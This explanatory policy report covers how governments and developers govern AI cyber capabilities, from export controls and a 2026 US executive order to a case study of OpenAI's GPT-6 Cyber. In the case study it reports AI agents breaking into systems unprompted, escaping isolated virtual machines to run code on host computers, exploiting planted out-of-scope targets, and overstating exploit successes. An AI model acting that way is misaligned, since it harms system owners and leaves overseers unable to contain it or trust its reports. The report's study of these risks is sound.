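Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or changes the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. Many exploits fit that description. The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical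 know-how.

The control on technology alarmed security researchers. Someone in Germany who finds a flaw in an American product has to explain to the vendor how an exploit would work, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. In the United States, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export, so a researcher might have needed a licence to discuss a bug with a foreign colleague in the same office. When the Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences. HP dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo the same year because moving exploits across borders was legally difficult.

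The department shelved its proposal and went back to the other members, who narrowed the text in December 2017. They exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology, and changed the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The American rule, which took effect in 2022, allows most exports without an individual licence. This exemption does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

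The 2013 text classified tools by what they do, which doesn't distinguish a thief from a tester hired by the hospital. The later rules also consider purpose, recipient and destination, so they roughly describe the actors, but they still have no baseline and no measure of how well a tool works. They also regulate transfers, which suits a surveillance company that ships a product, but a customer of an AI service receives only the exploit the model writes, never the model itself.

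### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's treatment of advanced models to the Wassenaar Arrangement's treatment of sensors and lasers, in that both treat the technology as a dual-use tool that a government wants to examine early. The order creates a test and a label and invites developers to cooperate, but it does not restrict exports.

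*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model performed.

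The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although many news reports describe them as the last 30 days before public release. A partner such as a hospital or bank could have more time with the model after the government's access period ends.

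Finally, the order bars reading any of these provisions as authority for a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model. Senator Mark Warner called the final text "watered-down" and said that a purely voluntary regime would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change from earlier drafts was a shorter deadline for the clearinghouse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* reports that the draft gave the government 90 days with each model, compared with 30 in the final order.

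The rest of the order concerns defence and law enforcement. It directs agencies to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures address hospitals' vulnerability and criminals' willingness to attack them, which a threshold on the model does not affect.

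### What the agencies have delivered

The order gave the agencies 30 days for most defensive tasks and 60 for the benchmark and the framework.

| Task | Due in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching directives for civilian agencies | 2 July | CISA issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | 2 July | The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July |
| Benchmark and threshold | 1 August | Classified, so outsiders cannot check them |
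| Voluntary framework | 1 August | Complete on time, according to the White House, but unpublished |

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended meetings about it. A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions.

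Testing a nearly finished model gives testers a better idea of what customers will get. But testing at that stage doesn't protect against a model that attacks during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The controls on staff access protect more directly against theft than against an agent that breaks out by itself.

The framework also leaves out open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. This is a serious gap in an adversarial framework, because an attacker who can't use a closed model can switch to an open one. The agencies may have left open models out because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. That would be a reason to test strong open models before release, when a warning could still make a difference. Even if the agencies never restrict open models, they need to test them to know the baseline.

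At least one Critical model has gone through the process. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the company nor the government has to publish the results or even say whether a review took place. The public therefore can't tell whether the reviewers asked for changes to Astra, or whether OpenAI would have released it regardless.

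Thirty days is also short compared with the time defenders need. At the median patching pace of 43 days, about 62% of vulnerable systems would still be unpatched when the review ended, even if the vendor released a patch on the first day. Reviewers can judge a model and warn a few vendors in that time, but most hospitals would not be ready.

### Gold Eagle

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to help with the flaws that AI models find. AI companies, banks, utilities and makers of open-source software use it to avoid scanning for the same flaws twice. Government and industry engineers then confirm the reports, rank them and work on fixes, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The White House would not name the participating companies.

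Participants report flaws that AI has found, and Gold Eagle removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to vendors through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon's disclosure platform. VINCE still handles ordinary disclosures, and companies still report live attacks separately. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this process in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) and advises participants to check their legal protection. A 2015 law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

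The White House (2026) promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before". Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered such promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Organisations would still have to install the patches.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the clearinghouse could also attract attackers, because it would collect sensitive details of models and threats in federal systems. A thief who copied Gold Eagle's queue would get confirmed flaws that have no patch yet, which are more useful for building exploits than the flaws in a public database. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and the research service says it is unclear how the government will pay for it.

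As an adversarial framework, the order is strongest on testing the model and helping defenders respond. Its public text has no list of attackers, no baseline and no date for reviewing the threshold as models or defences improve. The classified part may contain all three. Even if it does, reaching the threshold leads only to a request for access, and no test result obliges a developer to delay a release.

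### The dispute over secrecy

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. Published tests can contaminate training data and inflate scores. If the NSA published a benchmark made of unpatched flaws, attackers could use those flaws. A developer that knew the exact passing mark might also train a model to score just below it while leaving the model almost as useful to a criminal.

A columnist in Semafor's *View* adds that the review's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge could help with both attack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private. But he doubts there is much to hide yet, because private companies know more about AI safety than the government does and nobody can certify a model as safe.

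These arguments justify hiding the test questions, but they are much weaker reasons to hide what kind of capability triggers a review, how the government chooses trusted partners, or whether a given model went through the process. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have for decades published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could do the same for AI by publishing an initial screen based on computing power or capability and keeping the test that follows secret. Britain's AISI already publishes results for named models on its simulated networks.

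A threshold for cyber capability is harder to publish than one for encryption key length, because success on exploit tests depends on tools, budget and mitigations. But a description such as "exploits current, fully patched browsers without human help" would be enough to tell developers what to expect, without revealing any test questions.

The order also gives the NSA director a great deal of control. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that developers can neither see nor contest the NSA's benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer can decline to hand over its model but can't opt out of the label. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Mistakes are quite possible, since changing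 only the coding tool can nearly double a model's score.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they hold contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of OpenAI.

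The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If a model under review finds a zero-day in a widely used phone, the agency's spies may want to keep the flaw secret while the clearinghouse wants it fixed. The United States has an older process for weighing such choices, but the order doesn't mention it or specify who would decide.

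Smaller AI companies have a more commercial complaint. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It later invited others, but uninvited companies did not learn the contents. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics say Washington may be quietly choosing who gets a head start. Early access to a model that finds flaws is worth money to a security company, so the lack of public criteria for trusted partners would matter even if every choice were sensible.

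The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

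One of the exemptions the government claimed for the seven-page document covers classified information. In August, however, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified but the framework as unclassified. Either that description was wrong or part of the document has since become classified. The court may have to resolve the discrepancy.

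### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

The order bans licensing only under the powers it creates, and the government has other powers it can use to restrict models. In June 2026, soon after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' use of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction effectively took both models off the market, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

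A rule that restricts foreigners' access to a model can shut out Americans too. An online service usually doesn't know its customers' citizenship, and an American company that uses the model probably employs some foreign nationals. As with Wassenaar, letting such an employee use controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the building. A developer may find it simpler to switch the model off than to check every user's citizenship.

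The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy. The government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, then let the company offer them again. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and only a restricted group of users had access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Both cases came before the voluntary framework was due. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them, in which case their cooperation was not entirely voluntary.

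Unlike the order, the restriction imposed a consequence that a company could not refuse. The government also made lifting it conditional on better security, so it worked as a crude trigger for review. But nationality is a poor way to identify attackers. The restriction covered a Canadian defending a hospital's network but not a criminal in Ohio. The government published no threshold that would let other developers predict whether their models were next, and no estimate of what foreign attackers could do with the two models that they couldn't do with others.

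Since then the administration has mostly returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal controls to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access, a team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord covers attacks by the model itself, which the public text of the June order barely does. It doesn't set a level of capability or risk at which a company must stop.

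Mandatory rules may follow. A federal task force that Trump created on 4 October has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, says it is considering compulsory incident reports from AI developers. These would improve the record of observed misuse, most of which the companies now hold. Clayton also told an interviewer that companies are responsible if their products hack a website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

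### NIST's draft on misuse

NIST's AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is the closest American document to a full adversarial framework, but it is a nonbinding draft. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before the new administration rescinded the executive order that had prompted the work. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

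The draft recommends that a developer start before the model exists by writing threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, for what task and with what harm. The developer also estimates from earlier models whether the new one could help with such misuse, then decides what level of misuse risk is unacceptable and plans how to stay below it. Before release, it measures the model's capabilities, has red teams try to get past the safeguards, and protects the weights against theft. After release, it watches for misuse and publishes what it has learned.

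In the ransomware example, the developer would name the gang, test whether the model can turn a new flaw in a remote-access device into a reliable exploit, and compare the result with what the gang could already do. The second draft puts more weight on that comparison, which it calls marginal risk, and adds an appendix on cyber misuse. It also discusses open models and companies that build products on other firms' models.

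AI 800-1 includes the actors, paths, baseline, measurements and some triggers for review. Its decision rule is weak because each developer chooses its own limit. It also covers defenders in less detail, so a developer could follow the whole draft without estimating how quickly hospitals patch their software.

NIST's testing is further along than its guidance. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and CAISI can test in classified environments. Under the June order, however, NIST is only a consultant to the agencies that build the benchmark, and the NSA makes the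 decision.

### Europe, California and New York

Europe and two American states have binding laws that cover cyberattacks by or with AI models. The laws differ on whether they cover attacks in which a human uses a model as a tool.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory must assess, and defines it as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making them much easier for malicious actors. Its examples include "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling".

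California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's definition closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

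| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | Much the same as California |
| Duties before release | Assess the risk, add safeguards, report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Much the same as California |
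| Deadline for reporting incidents | 5 days for a serious cyber breach, 2 if critical infrastructure is disrupted | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

If the gang used a model to write an exploit, chose 300 hospitals to attack and caused $2 billion in damage, the sum would be large enough for California, but the law's wording on cyberattacks would not cover it because people directed the attack. In the Hugging Face break-in, nobody directed the agents to attack the company, but the known damage was far below the law's threshold. California's definition fits a disaster that an autonomous model causes, but not most of the cybercrime that exploits make possible today.

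SB 53 contains a partial baseline. It doesn't count information from a model if something substantially similar is publicly available from a source other than an AI model, so a model that repeats a published exploit isn't a concern for its developer. Information available only from other AI models still counts. A rival's release therefore doesn't raise the baseline, and companies can't each claim to have added nothing because an earlier model already supplied the same information.

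California's law lets each company choose its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, but requires the company to publish them and follow what it has published. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, within limits. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law but kept its halt clause in the separate Preparedness Framework, so a court might find that California cannot enforce that clause.

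The EU code requires much more analysis of the attacker. Signatories must model how harm could occur and consider how many malicious actors there are, how capable they are and what they want. Their effort to elicit a model's abilities must match what those actors could realistically manage, so a few low-effort prompts aren't enough. The code also lists the balance between attack and defence as a consideration, and requires signatories to state which threat actors their protection of the model's weights can withstand.

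The code sets no common limit on risk. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable, much as OpenAI does, so two companies could reach different decisions about the same exploit-writing model. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law with fines. This gives outsiders a real check on companies, but its effectiveness depends on how much officials know about exploits.

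### China's framework and its vulnerability rules

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* also treats cyberattack as a misuse risk. A national standards committee published it in 2024 and issued version 2.0 in September 2025. The first version warned that AI can automate attacks or make them more efficient, and listed finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails. It concluded that AI makes attacks easier to carry out and harder to defend against.

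Version 2.0 adds five risk levels for AI, based on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Including use and scale is sensible, but the framework doesn't specify which exploit tests a model must take, who the attacker is or what that attacker could do without AI. It is also non-binding guidance. The E-T-C method from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI describes the threat much more clearly, but it is not a government standard.

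China has binding rules on vulnerabilities, which apply however a flaw is found. Regulations in force since September 2021 require a company that learns of a flaw in its product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish details before a patch exists, or share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rules also ban publishing or supplying programs made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger networks.

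An AI model that finds thousands of flaws would make this reporting system more valuable to defenders, and also to Chinese intelligence services if they can see the reports. Microsoft warned in 2022 that the rules might let parts of the Chinese government stockpile vulnerabilities for use as weapons. The rules set a deadline for vendors to report a flaw to the state, but no comparable deadline for the state to help them fix it. The American order gives the NSA a role in both the model reviews and the clearinghouse, so foreign vendors have some reason to worry about the US government too.

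## Applying the framework to GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities, write exploits for them and propose patches in authorised security work. The company released it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and rated it Critical. Its customers routinely ask for exploits, so a blanket refusal to write them would defeat its purpose. Safety depends mostly on who has access to the model, what they do with it and how fast other people fix the flaws it finds.

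### What the model can do

*OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the largest demonstration, a search of the Linux kernel in mid-October. One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines in 30 hours. A last group wrote exploits and tested them on machines running a common Linux distribution with its standard protections on. In these tests, 1,169 exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Some exploits relied on the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

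Other people had also found some of these flaws. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, after ten days, Linux developers had patched 61 of them and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. That leaves 588 previously unknown flaws, the same number CNA gives. The overlap matters for the threat model because if other people had found 38% of the same flaws, some attackers could be finding them too.

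The run cost $1,213,430 in computing at OpenAI's own prices, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. OpenAI compared this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking competitions have paid for similar Linux exploits, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. This comparison overstates the model's cost advantage, because the figure excludes the time staff spent reviewing the results and no competition would pay those prices for 948 exploits. A more useful comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 kernel vulnerabilities in the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

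OpenAI ran the kernel study itself, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* remarks that the report also reads like marketing. The Firefox results have more outside support because Mozilla, which makes the browser, classified 81 previously unknown flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. Earlier AI models had already searched the same code.

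The gains over Astra are smaller on benchmarks. Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's system card, as reported by Atom Heart Magazine, an Italian online publication. The web-testing scores come from ETV Bharat.

| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| ExploitGym, hardened version | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | 87.0% | 85.4% |
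| Web penetration testing, share of flaws found | 40.3% | 32% |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks completed at least once | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber | 90 of 288 | 96 of 288 |

GPT-6 Cyber's hardened ExploitGym score should worry defenders most. In the original study, standard mitigations stopped about 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, but GPT-6 Cyber's score falls by only about a quarter on OpenAI's hardened version. If that version uses similar mitigations, they are much less effective against GPT-6 Cyber than they were against Mythos Preview seven months earlier.

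On FrontierCyber, by contrast, the specialist model did slightly worse than Astra. It solved none of the 15 hardest challenges and did not defeat any fully hardened target. The test uses current, real software and hardware, with no flaw or route planted for the model to find. Irregular, which runs the test, had earlier reported 86 successes out of 226 (38%) for Astra. Astra's score is now 33%, but the set has grown since then, so the drop does not mean that the model got worse.

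### Whether the results fit Critical

The kernel results nearly meet the first of OpenAI's two alternative conditions for Critical, which is developing zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help. Hundreds of the flaws were new, the exploits worked with standard protections on, and agents handled every stage up to the human review. But all the flaws were in one codebase, and the targets were stock desktop systems.

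The other discoveries are harder to fit to the wording. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber alongside other OpenAI models to write exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The flaw could let an attacker run code remotely in affected applications, but the researchers may have supplied some of the skill needed to write the exploits. For Firefox, OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and proposed patches, which establish that the flaws are real but don't demonstrate control of a fully protected browser.

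Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, put a model on a mock power plant network and gave it almost no information. The model separated the industrial machines from the ordinary office systems by itself. It then found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that control when a circuit breaker trips. This is closer to the second condition, a new attack strategy carried out from start to finish, though the test used a laboratory network rather than a working power plant.

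AISI later provided stronger evidence about Astra itself. AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has better security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical success cost $429 with Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

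The result is weaker because a set-up error gave both models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

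AISI's and Irregular's results seem to conflict because they describe different kinds of target. A company network has many machines, accounts and connections, so an intruder can avoid the best-defended ones, whereas a fully hardened product leaves only one well-guarded way in. A model may therefore take over a carefully run network without being able to defeat its best-protected product.

The published results for GPT-6 Cyber do not strictly prove that it meets either condition, but the Critical rating is still right. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, and six fewer successes on FrontierCyber are poor evidence that extra security training made the model safer. OpenAI also has a recent reason to distrust its lower estimates, because its president, Brockman, admitted in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face break-in showed the company had underestimated what its models could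 do to real systems.

### What an attacker would gain

The 948 kernel exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so a ransomware gang targeting a hospital would still need a stolen password or a flaw in a remote-access device to get in. Once inside, it could use a kernel exploit to turn a limited account into full control. OpenAI's own agents did this in an incident that SecurityWeek reported in August, using a Linux kernel flaw to get root access to a machine and then moving through the connected systems. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, although there seemed to be no reports of anyone else using it.

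For ransomware against a small company, Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of gaining higher privileges at 70%. If a kernel exploit raised that to 100%, the chance that an attempt ends in payment would rise from 3.3% to 4.7%, but only where the relevant machines run Linux. The Brotli flaw, or a new flaw in the remote-access device itself, would help the gang more at the point of entry.

The gain also depends on what the attacker could use instead. Astra is nearly as skilled, scoring within six percentage points of GPT-6 Cyber on ExploitGym, and far more people can use it, but it refuses much of this work. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed all but one of the tasks (95%), while Astra refused them all, even through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for everyday defensive work. For anyone who has to ask a model for an exploit, GPT-6 Cyber's main advantage over Astra is that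 it refuses less of this work.

A thief who copied the model's weights would see much less difference, because he could steal Astra instead and train away its refusals. A state service with its own exploit developers would care more about the model's low price and speed than about how rarely it refuses.

Refusals also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A filter can err by refusing a defender or by helping an attacker, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a working exploit, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest defenders. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers and 10% of the defenders would stop 90 attackers and turn away 990 defenders.

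If identity checks leave only one attacker among the 10,000, the same filter blocks about 1,000 defenders to stop that attacker. It then makes sense to remove most of the refusals, provided the checks are that effective. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber cooperated with 96% of exploit-development requests and 97% of red-teaming requests, according to Atom Heart Magazine.

Training a model to refuse less does not make it better at everything. The Next Web noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the previous specialist model, did worse than the general model, Sol, at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed write-ups. A vendor with a long queue of vulnerability reports needs a clear report at least as much as a clever exploit, so the general model would serve some defenders better.

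### Four actors and the checks on them

Customers reach GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for advanced work such as penetration testing and exploit development. Harm could come from four sources: an approved user who abuses the model, an outsider with a stolen account, a thief who takes the weights, and the model itself, if it goes beyond its assignment. Each of OpenAI's checks addresses some of these.

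| Check | Actor it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Verification of the business or person, review of intended uses, legal attestation | Approved users, including impostors |
| Agreed limits on permitted activity and on access for third parties | Approved users |
| Single sign-on, multi-factor login, managed devices, physical security keys, a list of permitted network addresses | Account thieves |
| Monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation | Approved users, account thieves and the model |
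| Isolation of the model and encryption of its saved copies | Thieves of the weights |
| Training to stay within scope, sandboxes, review of actions, human oversight | The model |

OpenAI tells applicants that companies go through a business check by Persona, an outside verification firm, and then OpenAI's own suitability review. Approval for Daybreak Blue does not include approval for Red. Individual researchers can join Red only by invitation, and must prove their identity and show that they work in the field.

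These checks would hinder a group like GTG-1002, which got Claude's help by claiming to be a security firm, because it would now need a real or convincingly forged firm. But the harm depends on the target, which a background check on the customer doesn't cover. A legitimate tester could use the model against a hospital that never hired her. OpenAI can ask for proof of permission or watch for signs that it is missing, but it can seldom tell from a prompt who owns a machine.

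Account thieves face the most concrete obstacles. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, a physical key that nobody can phish or copy makes a compromised account much more expensive to create and resell. Restricting access to approved network addresses stops a thief from using stolen credentials on their own network. An intruder who takes over the customer's computer is harder to stop, because they are using the approved device and address, and perhaps the customer's key. OpenAI can then detect the intruder only from the pattern of requests.

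Those account checks don't hinder someone who steals the weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies of the model. An easier form of theft is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers and gets a rough copy without breaking into anything. OpenAI told reporters that it was seeing more attempts at this, and a customer who can ask for thousands of exploits is well placed to try.

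A thief might prefer to steal the model's findings rather than the model itself. OpenAI had reported 304 critical kernel findings to the maintainers by 5 November. Even if the 588 unknown flaws included all of those and the 43 flaws with patches in preparation, more than 200 flaws had working exploits but had not been reported. OpenAI has good reasons to send its reports gradually, but in the meantime it has to guard zero-days that an intelligence service would find immediately useful.

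To test the model itself, OpenAI planted targets outside the assignment, as it had done with Astra. GPT-6 Cyber exploited them in 0.07% of tests, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 49.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With explicit safety instructions, its rate fell to zero. That is a large improvement, but 0.07% is still seven violations in every 10,000 such assignments. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that the training included a simulation of the summer's break-in, so this result, like Astra's, may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

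A sandbox would not reliably contain the rest. In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined vulnerabilities to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. It recommends that its customers also use sandboxes, review the model's actions and have humans oversee high-risk work. But customers may be less careful than OpenAI, and the model will do most of its work on their networks.

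### How many defenders should have it

Anthropic and OpenAI started from opposite positions on access. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* puts the figure at 11, probably because it counts only the main partners. A week later OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less powerful model, to thousands of verified defenders. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI stated its principle that access should be broad but should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

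With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach. It first gave access to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to admit the rest over the following weeks. The others got GPT-5.6 Cyber, which scores 32.1% on ExploitGym.

A small risk per customer becomes a large overall risk when there are thousands of customers. Suppose each customer has a 0.1% chance per year of an account takeover that nobody notices in time. The chance of at least one such takeover in a year is about 5% with 50 customers and 95% with 3,000. A broad programme therefore has to assume that some accounts will be taken over, and it depends much more than a small one on catching misuse quickly.

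A few well-chosen customers, however, can protect many people. Mozilla needs only one approved team to fix Firefox for everyone who installs the update, and the same is true of companies that make operating systems and cloud services. This approach helps much less with software that a hospital commissioned for itself, because no large vendor will examine it.

The charge of favouring large firms is strongest here. A big company already has managed devices, single sign-on and a compliance department, while a lone researcher has to wait for an invitation. Axios lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the firms that OpenAI allowed to build its cyber models into their products and services. A small hospital may well benefit from those products, but it will have to buy them. The firms also get a head start on competitors that OpenAI has not admitted.

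OpenAI has responded with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), a $1 billion programme for organisations that provide essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says the subsidised access will last six months and invites local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. A water utility with one overworked administrator can use the credits to find more flaws but may still have nobody free to install the patches. Training helps a little, but paying for staff would probably help more.

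Larger firms are also easier to vet and usually better at protecting an account, so some of their advantage follows from the threat model. OpenAI could reduce the rest by publishing its criteria and the share of small applicants it accepts. It could also let a trusted body, such as a university or an open-source foundation, run the secure machines for researchers who have none.

### The load on maintainers

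Finding a flaw doesn't help until someone repairs it, and for open-source software that person is often a volunteer. Monthly vulnerability disclosures have more than doubled since the start of 2026, according to figures that Google's threat analysts published in October, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. The number of exploited vulnerabilities followed a similar trend, which is worse than earlier in the year, when disclosures rose sharply but exploitation seemed to stay flat.

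To limit the burden on maintainers, OpenAI's researchers review every kernel exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything. On the Linux community's advice, they started with the most serious flaws. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but people found that 20 had used a different zero-day from the assigned one. Without the review, a maintainer could have received a patch for the wrong flaw.

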